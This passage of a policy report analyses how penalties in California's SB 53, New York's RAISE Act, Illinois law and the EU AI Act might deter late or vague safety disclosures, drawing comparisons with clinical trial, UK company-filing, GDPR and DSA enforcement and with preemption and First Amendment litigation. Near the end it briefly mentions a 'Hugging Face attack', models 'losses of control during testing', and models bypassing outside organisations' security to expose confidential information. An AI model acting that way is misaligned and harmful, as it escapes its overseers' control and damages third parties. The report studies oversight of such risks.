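Because the states can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. A company can break a promise to finish a particular test 14 days before every launch, but probably not a promise to do "appropriate testing."

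SB 53 leaves plenty of room for ambiguous wording. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a flexible law with requirements "that companies can fill in as they establish best practices". OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex partly by pointing to such ambiguity, but its more precise promise of risk tiers left it more exposed.

The penalties currently give developers little financial reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose a framework contains ten precise promises and the company has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. It can expect to break one promise every two years. If one broken promise in ten leads to California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the precise promises cost the company an average of $50,000 a year. Bad publicity and lawyers' fees are probably a bigger concern.

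Raising the maximum penalty would make companies more tempted to replace specific promises with generalities. With a maximum of $1.5 billion and the same probabilities, the ten promises would have an expected cost of $75 million a year if courts imposed the full amount. Legislators who want larger penalties therefore also need to specify how much detail a framework must contain. Otherwise, companies could face larger penalties for breaking promises that commit them to little.

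The laws limit this vagueness by listing the topics a framework must cover and, in New York, by requiring detail. Companies must also publish and justify changes, so critics can see when a company weakens its framework. But Illinois's auditors may struggle to judge a framework that commits the company to almost nothing.

Until California settles how detailed a framework must be, uncertainty about the requirement will also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell show that courts reduce the incentive to obey the law both when they clear violators and when they punish companies that complied. If courts cleared a fifth of the violators before them and punished a fifth of the compliant companies, the difference in expected penalty between breaking the law and obeying it would be 60% of what it would be without errors.

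### Would the Commission impose a large fine?

Becker's theory recommends high fines for a regulator with few staff, because an authority can save money by investigating fewer cases and fining each offender more, as long as the expected fine stays the same. On paper, the EU fits this recommendation. The AI Office has only a few dozen enforcement staff, and the maximum fine for the largest developers is in the billions.

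The EU's high maximum fine deters developers only if the Commission actually imposes large fines. Because fines must be proportionate, a court would probably not uphold a $1.5 billion fine for a training summary published a week late. A developer will consider the fine the Commission is likely to impose rather than the maximum. If it expects a 5% chance of a $30 million fine, its expected penalty is $1.5 million, which is little more than California's maximum.

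Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, objects that a maximum fine based on a company's total revenue can be far out of proportion to its AI business. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion. The maximum fine of 3% of total revenue would be about $8.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of that AI revenue. Nagrath argues that such fines would take money from research and discourage American companies from innovating, while Chinese competitors with few European customers would face no comparable burden.

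This is a reasonable objection to imposing the maximum fine on a diversified company for a minor breach, but the proportionality requirement already addresses that case. It is a weaker objection to the maximum itself. Companies such as Microsoft and Google build AI into products that have other main purposes, so a fine based on AI revenue alone would lead to long disputes about which sales to count. The objection also hardly applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn most of their money from AI.

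Political pressure may matter more than the legal argument. President Trump has threatened the EU over a fine for Google under another law, and the Commission has wide discretion over whether to open a case, so it could avoid a confrontation by accepting a company's promises instead. Christoph warns that if the first formal talks produce only vague assurances, companies "will draw the obvious conclusion about the office's appetite for confrontation". He notes that online platforms took their duties under EU law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, before it had fined anyone.

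The Commission can deter a developer with a fine far below its maximum. If the developer with $50 billion in revenue thought it had a 20% chance of being fined, a $48 million fine would be enough to offset its gain from launching a week early. That is about 3% of the maximum, and the Commission could defend it in court by showing how much the company had earned by launching early.

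## How have penalties for late disclosure worked in other fields?

In other fields, penalties for late documents have worked best where they apply automatically. When a regulator must decide whether to impose them, even very large penalties have often gone unused. The fields below differ in many ways besides their penalties, so comparing them shows only correlations.

| Document | Penalty | What triggers it | Use so far | Share on time |
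|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical trial results | Up to $10,000, then up to $10,000 a day | FDA decision, after a notice and 30 days to comply | No fines listed by July 2026 | 41% in 2019 |
| UK company accounts | £150 to £7,500, doubled for a second late year | Automatic | 303,412 penalties in 2025–26 | About 88% of small companies in one study |
| EU data breach notices | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | Regulator's decision | Individual fines, such as €450,000 for Twitter | Unknown |
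| EU platform transparency | Up to 6% of turnover | European Commission decision | First fine, €120 million, in December 2025 | Unknown |

### Clinical trials: daily fines on paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine companies and universities that fail to publish the results of clinical trials. Under a 2007 law, a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for it, must post the results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The deadline is one year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. A later rule clarified which trials the law covers, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

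The FDA can fine a sponsor that violates its disclosure rules for clinical trials up to $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. It can add a fine of up to $10,000 a day, but the sponsor first gets a chance to comply. The agency sends a "Pre-Notice" and then, if necessary, a formal Notice of Noncompliance, according to its list of notices and penalties, *ClinicalTrials.gov*. The sponsor risks a fine only if it does not correct the violation within 30 days of the formal notice, so in practice the daily fine punishes ignoring the FDA rather than missing the deadline.

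*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, a 2020 paper in *The Lancet* by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, measured how sponsors responded. They downloaded the registry's data repeatedly from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of these trials and on time or late for 63.8%, which left 1,523 without results. The share reported on time stopped rising in July 2018.

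DeVito and colleagues found no fines and no public record of any other enforcement of the rule. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by then. In their summary, they wrote that poor compliance was "likely to reflect lack of enforcement by regulators". That is plausible, but their study cannot prove it because there was no period with fines to compare with the period without them.

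Their figures also show that some sponsors comply without being fined. After adjusting for other differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The odds for sponsors with the most registered trials were about 12 times those for sponsors with the fewest. All faced the same law, so the difference probably comes from something else, such as having staff who file these reports regularly. Large AI developers resemble the experienced sponsors in this respect.

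Once a trial was overdue, however, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. The study does not explain why. A university may miss a deadline because it neglected the paperwork, while a company that normally files on time may have decided not to publish. If so, the missing reports are more likely to contain bad news, and the same could be true of missing AI safety documents.

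#### What has the FDA done since?

On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not completed the registry's quality checks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2,200 sponsors*. The letters were reminders rather than formal notices. The agency said results were missing for 29.6% of the trials it had analysed. The figure was 36% in 2019, but the two may not be comparable because the FDA did not say which period it had examined, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out.

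The FDA had sent only 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. Its list shows no fine for any of the eight recipients. The lack of fines does not by itself prove that the agency is reluctant to impose them, because some recipients may have avoided one by complying after the notice. The small number of notices is better evidence of that reluctance.

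The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to issue at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors who still refused to comply, according to the agency's reply (FDA, 2024). The FDA agreed to publish its Pre-Notices but rejected the request for fines, citing its discretion (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* quotes an FDA spokesperson describing the 2026 reminders as outreach "designed to promote voluntary compliance". The European Commission has promised a similarly cooperative start under the AI Act.

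A disclosure law may increase reporting even without fines. Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, studied trials behind the approval of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered, and for 10 of the 101 that it did not. This before-and-after comparison is small, and the companies had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they needed its approval to sell their drugs.

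*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that 46% of the universities' trials had results on the registry, compared with 77% of trials under US reporting mandates in another study. The paper infers from this that mandates help even when nobody enforces the fines. But this is only a correlation, and the trials under the mandates may already have had better-organised sponsors.

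### UK company accounts: small penalties that nobody has to decide on

Companies House, the UK's company registry, penalises every company that files its annual accounts late. Private companies have nine months to file after their financial year ends, and public companies have six. The penalty applies from the first day of delay and rises in steps the later the accounts are. The amounts have not changed since they increased in February 2009, and Gordons' *Company late filing penalties increasing from 1st Feb* lists the old and new figures.

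| Delay | Private company, before 2009 | Private company, since 2009 | Public company, since 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | £100 | £150 | £750 |
| 1 to 3 months | £100 | £375 | £1,500 |
| 3 to 6 months | £250 | £750 | £3,000 |
| 6 to 12 months | £500 | £1,500 | £7,500 |
| More than 12 months | £1,000 | £1,500 | £7,500 |

Companies House doubles its late filing penalty if a company is late two years in a row. The registrar cannot cancel the penalty, and can decline to collect it only in exceptional circumstances, such as a fire that destroys a company's records a few days before the deadline (Companies House, *Late filing penalties*). An accountant's illness is not normally a good enough reason. In the year to March 2026, the registrars waived 3.4% of the value of penalties, according to Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

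#### Did the penalties make companies punctual?

Fewer than 60% of companies filed on time before the UK introduced these penalties in 1992, according to CMS's *Holding companies to account*. By about 2010, roughly 90% of the companies in a large academic sample filed on time. The penalties probably helped, but that sample included only small, active companies, and filing had become easier by then.

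The effect of the 2009 increase is harder to see. CMS reports that more than 230,000 companies missed their deadlines in the year before the increase. In 2017–18 the registry issued 218,884 penalties, according to Companies House's *How to avoid a late filing penalty* (2018), even though there were more companies by then. Higher penalties may have deterred lateness, but the financial crisis and other changes in the same decade may also have affected the figures.

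The registry issued more penalties in 2025–26 (303,412) than in 2017–18, mainly because far more companies were registered. The rate fell slightly, from about 5.8 penalties per 100 registered companies in 2017–18 (using the register size in Company Watch's *Trend*, 2024) to 5.5 in 2025–26. Inflation has reduced the real value of the penalties since 2009, without any obvious rise in lateness.

Doubling the penalty does not seem to have stopped repeat offenders. Before 2009, more than a quarter of late companies had also been late the year before, according to CMS. In 2025–26, 24% of penalties were doubled. Forsters' *New Year's Resolution* reports that the number of companies penalised for filing more than six months late in consecutive years rose from 3,418 in 2019–20 to 11,463 in 2023–24, and attributes the rise partly to financial difficulties.

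Many of these companies never pay their penalties. Companies House collected £93.2 million in late-filing penalties in 2025–26 and wrote off £106.9 million, including debts from earlier years. Accountancy Age's *UK companies fall short on late filing fines, raising enforcement concerns* (2025) reports concern that the penalties lack "teeth". Collecting penalties would be a much smaller problem with AI developers that earn billions.

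#### The best causal evidence concerns the deadline

*The timeliness of UK private company financial reporting* (Clatworthy and Peel, 2016) followed 31,147 small private companies through the two years in which the UK cut the filing period from ten months to nine. After the change, the median company filed two weeks earlier, and the share filing within nine months rose from about 59% to 88%. Many companies filed almost exactly 30 days earlier than they had the year before.

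The same change raised the share of late companies from just under 8% to 11.6%. Companies therefore responded strongly to the deadline, but some did not speed up enough to meet it.

This study comes closer to showing cause and effect than the other evidence because it compared the same companies immediately before and after a change in the law. But it had no comparison group that kept the old deadline, and a recession may have made some companies late. It also provides little evidence about the effect of penalty size, because late companies faced the new, higher amounts in both years.

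Belgium doesn't charge companies for filing their accounts late until a month after the deadline. Companies whose financial year ends in December must file by the end of July, but the surcharge starts on 1 September, at €120 or €400 depending on the company's size, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Filing fee surcharge and appeal procedure*. About one in four companies had missed the deadline for their 2024 accounts, according to The Brussels Times' *Over 200,000 companies fail to submit annual accounts on time*. The month without a surcharge may be part of the reason, though Belgium also differs from the UK in other ways.

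The UK system also has a gap, because Companies House bases the penalty on the date the accounts arrive and so cannot bill a company that never files. The law deals with those companies by making failure to file a criminal offence, for which directors can be fined personally. The penalty sections of the American AI laws do not make executives personally liable for a missing report.

### Data protection: fines for telling the regulator late

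The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The maximum fine for missing this deadline is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. New York and Illinois also allow 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for reporting a data breach late and failing to document it properly. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private posts public. A contractor reported the bug on 26 December 2018, but Twitter did not notify the regulator until 8 January 2019. The company argued that its Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible for the data, had learned of the breach only on 7 January. The regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known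 by 3 January, and would have if Twitter had followed its own procedures.

The decision took almost two years. The Irish regulator first proposed a fine of $150,000 to $300,000, but its counterparts in other EU countries objected that this was too low, and the EU's data protection board told the regulator to increase it. The final fine was still less than 1% of the maximum.

The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Twitter received a fine of almost the same size for reporting only about two days late. Different regulators decided the two cases, and Twitter's fine also covered poor record-keeping, but the amounts suggest that GDPR fines do not reliably grow with delay.

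Nobody can calculate how many companies meet the 72-hour deadline, because concealed breaches do not appear in any statistics, so it is unclear whether these fines made companies report faster. AI incident reports have the same problem. The Twitter decision is more useful as a legal guide, because it shows how a regulator can start counting the 72 hours before the right person inside the company knows about the breach.

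### X: the Commission's first platform fine

The European Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The case is the closest available precedent for the AI Act because the same institution fined a large American technology company for transparency failures.

The Commission found three breaches, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, and SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025):

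- X sold "verified" blue checkmarks without meaningfully verifying the buyers, which deceived users;
- its public archive of advertisements was not transparent or reliably accessible;
- it did not give researchers the access to public data that the law requires.

X's advertising and research failures resemble missing safety documentation, because it withheld information that outsiders needed to study the platform's risks. Its blue checkmarks are more like a false statement.

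The Commission opened the case in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. The decision took almost two years, even though researchers could see that they had no access. Besides fining X, the Commission gave it 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. If a platform does not comply, the DSA lets the Commission add periodic penalty payments, which it cannot impose on model providers under the AI Act.

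Musk, X and xAI Holdings challenged the decision before the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The Commission had imposed the fine on all three, not only on the company that runs the service. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" in a statement published by ADF International, a conservative legal advocacy group. The group argues that the Commission defines the rules, investigates and punishes without meaningful checks. That criticism would also apply to the AI Act, but it understates the role of the court, which can cancel the fine.

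The fine also angered US officials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on all American technology platforms. Later that month, his department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. An official considering a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would have reason to take the risk of a similar reaction into account.

### What carries over to AI developers?

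The UK penalties are far too small to copy. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in £7,500 in about six seconds. But the UK's largest companies face the same penalties and are rarely late. Clatworthy and Peel cite earlier studies in which close to 100% of companies listed on the stock market filed on time. Investors need accounts to value a company's shares, and they would notice at once if the accounts were missing. They have less immediate use for an AI safety report, so its publication would depend more on the penalty for withholding it.

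Legislators could copy the automatic trigger and use larger sums. This would suit transparency reports, whose dates are public. A daily charge based on revenue could start on launch day and stop when the company publishes its report. The daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement in New York and Illinois is the closest to this, but it is not automatic.

A penalty for an incomplete report would be harder to automate than one for a late report. Companies House rejects accounts that lack a signature, and an official could similarly check an AI report for the required headings, but deciding whether its risk summary is honest takes expertise and judgement. If only the date triggered a penalty, a company could avoid it by publishing a poor document on time.

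The FDA's record shows that deadlines can go unmet when penalties depend on an official's decision. Missing trial results were publicly visible and potential fines ran into billions, yet most sponsors still missed the deadline. However, the FDA had to police thousands of trials, many of them run by universities with little money. California has only a handful of companies to watch and could check each of their launches by hand. It therefore has less need for an automatic penalty, but enforcement still depends on its attorney general being willing to sue.

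The Commission's €120 million fine against X, about $141 million at the time, suggests that it will penalise a powerful company for poor transparency. The developer in the earlier example gains $9.6 million by launching a week early. A fine as large as X's would outweigh that gain if the developer thought it had at least a 7% chance of paying it.

Slow enforcement may be the larger problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra about seven months apart. If the Commission took as long to decide a case about a missing AI document as it did to decide the X case, the developer could have replaced the model several times before the decision. A fine could still deter the next violation, but a safety report published after two years would come too late for most of the model's users.

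## Could the courts or Congress block or replace the state penalties?

Congress and the courts could each block the state penalties, but neither had by early December 2026. Congress can override the state laws by passing a federal law, which is called preemption. Courts can strike them down under the First Amendment, which limits when a state can force a company to publish something. The First Amendment is the more immediate threat because a federal appeals court has already heard a case that could weaken SB 53, while Congress has passed nothing that preempts it.

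### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he told the US attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). He also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to restrict broadband funding for states that keep them, as S&P Global Market Intelligence reports.

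The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026, according to its staff memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* named SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the list could cover, and two members of the House asked the Commerce Department to include the RAISE Act. Six weeks after the deadline, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) said only that the Commerce Department had been due to publish the list.

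Colorado's law, the only one Trump singled out in the order, aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case. This appears to be the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department argues that the law compels discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. That argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they require documents about catastrophic risk and don't regulate how companies treat different groups of people.

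No federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have followed. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the task force to argue that state laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. Neither argument looks strong here. SB 53 treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales even though most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. There is also no federal rule on frontier AI frameworks for SB 53 to conflict with.

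Trump cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. Under the Constitution, federal statutes take priority over state law, but an executive order instructs the president's own officials. It can displace state law only where Congress has given the president or an agency that power. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* makes the same point by contrasting the task force with the Airline Deregulation Act, which Congress passed. To block a state AI law, the DOJ task force has to sue and win, and until then the law remains enforceable, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) notes.

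Federal agencies face the same limit. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on whether state AI laws were obstructing telecommunications services. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the commission has no authority over information services like AI and so cannot preempt state laws on them (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

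Trump's order does not seem to have deterred the states much, since New York finalized the RAISE Act and Illinois enacted its own law after he issued it.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI is also suing California over AB 2013, a law that requires AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. AB 2013 has no penalty clause of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that a legislative analysis identified the Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it.

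The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would suspend enforcement against it during the case. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, taking its trade secrets and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

The speech argument depends on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

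- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
- Intermediate scrutiny covers commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, is the easiest to pass. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably serve a substantial interest without an undue burden.

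Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasons that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because people can use the summaries to choose between AI models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to change the political slant of its models. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and noted that the remarks about bias came from a labour federation that backed the bill.

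He then chose intermediate scrutiny. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires, but the Supreme Court has rarely applied that case outside disputes over misleading advertisements. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but accepted that later evidence might show that they are of little use or that California asks for too much. xAI therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

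Bernal rejected the vagueness argument for now, reasoning that the list of topics makes "high-level summary" clear enough, even though the list is not exhaustive. California could use that reasoning to defend SB 53, which also lists topics without specifying how much detail each needs.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its July filing, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.

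### Would the same reasoning protect safety documents?

A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosures may be a better guide to SB 53 than the xAI case, because it deals with reports on risk. The court decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026, nine days before it heard xAI's appeal. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) calls the ruling a partial victory for the business groups that had sued.

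The judges let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They treated these reports as commercial speech, comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But they held that it is probably unconstitutional to require companies to report emissions from suppliers and customers, which the companies do not control, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk.

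The second of these is a concern for California. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required predictions about uncertain events and value judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state. A challenger could describe SB 53 in the same way, because the state defines catastrophic risk, no model has yet caused such a catastrophe, and people disagree sharply about how likely one is.

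California would answer that SB 53 is mostly about a company's own product. A developer reports which tests it ran and the results, much as a factory reports its own emissions. The developer chooses its own method and does not have to adopt the state's view of how dangerous AI is. This answer seems persuasive for test results and descriptions of safeguards, but less so for a developer's conclusion that a risk is low or acceptable, because that is a judgment.

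The requirements to publish a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses in a transparency report are therefore the least likely to be blocked, because these are plain facts that customers can use. The frontier AI framework requirement is more open to challenge. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state can make companies disclose their existing policies, but it blocked a requirement to report on controversial topics the state had picked, such as hate speech. SB 53 also picks the topics a framework must cover, although how a company protects its model weights is a far less divisive topic.

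The confidential summaries of internal-use risks may be the hardest to defend. They contain judgments about risk, and customers never see them, so California could not argue that they help people choose a model. Incident reports are also confidential, but they record past events.

SB 53 could survive even strict scrutiny, since preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest. The parties would dispute whether California could serve that interest while compelling less speech. In the climate case, the judges pointed to voluntary disclosure and direct limits on emissions as alternatives. An AI developer could likewise argue that the state should regulate dangerous models directly. It would be odd for that argument to succeed, because legislators chose disclosure as the lighter option.

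#### What would a ruling do to the penalties?

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could affect the transparency rules in all three state laws. The immediate effect would be narrower, because xAI has asked for protection only for itself and a Ninth Circuit precedent does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California in the case, expects the courts to lean towards the state. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation called xAI's chances "probably pretty low".

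A developer could withhold a document, wait for the attorney general to seek a penalty, and then argue in its defense that the duty violates the First Amendment. If it lost, it would owe the penalty. Suing first for an injunction would be safer, since the state could not collect while the injunction lasted. But US courts have not settled whether a state can later penalize a company for what it did under an injunction that a higher court overturns.

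A court might also strike down one duty and leave the rest. In the climate case, a lower court must now decide whether the emissions law can remain in force without its invalid part. If a court struck down only SB 53's requirement for risk summaries, a developer could still owe a penalty for a missing incident report.

The legal position could change quickly because the climate ruling was divided and preliminary. WilmerHale considers further review likely, either by a larger panel of the same court or by the Supreme Court.

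### Which federal bills would keep the state penalties?

Congress could block or replace the state penalties by statute. In 2025, it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but removed it from a budget bill. According to Mills, a House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate how people deploy and use AI.

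That distinction would be hard to apply to SB 53. California requires the transparency report when a company deploys a model, so the report might survive. The framework covers both development and deployment. A company would probably argue that the summaries of internal-use risks concern development, while the state would reply that using a model inside a company counts as use.

The other main proposals would add federal sanctions. A proposal from Senators Schatz and Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, with the daily penalties described earlier. Three more proposals would each create a regulator in the same department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's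 MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

| Proposal | Main sanction reported | Effect on state penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | No preemption reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Government can block a dangerous model | Stronger state laws stay |
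| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Stronger state laws stay |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Liability to third parties; government can block a dangerous model | Stronger state laws stay |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (discussion draft) | No new penalty reported | Suspends those tied to AI development for three years |

The Schatz–Warner penalty would reach California's $1 million maximum after four days and the three states' combined $3 million after 12. But it would apply to a missing safety document only if the new board's standards required that document.

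Schiff's approval requirement could deter late documents more effectively than any of these sums. If the regulator refused to approve a model until its paperwork was complete, then without anyone having to sue, the developer in the earlier example, with $50 billion in revenue, would lose about $9.6 million for each week of delay.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the Schatz–Warner bill by October, and Trump's stated policy is a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI.

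### OpenAI's request to California

California could also change SB 53. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Its request followed the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 had not required the company to report.

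OpenAI wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. None of the changes Constantin describes would alter the $1 million maximum penalty or the 15-day deadline for incident reports.

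The request could still expose developers to more penalties. If legislators added this conduct to the list of critical safety incidents, OpenAI and its competitors would have to report it and could be penalized for failing to do so. If ten events like OpenAI's losses of control during testing met the new definition and a company reported none of them, its maximum penalty would be $10 million.

The company made its request ten days before the Legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills, so any amendment would realistically have to wait until 2027. An amendment would have some support in Sacramento, where Governor Newsom and Senator Wiener have both spoken in favour of broader rules.
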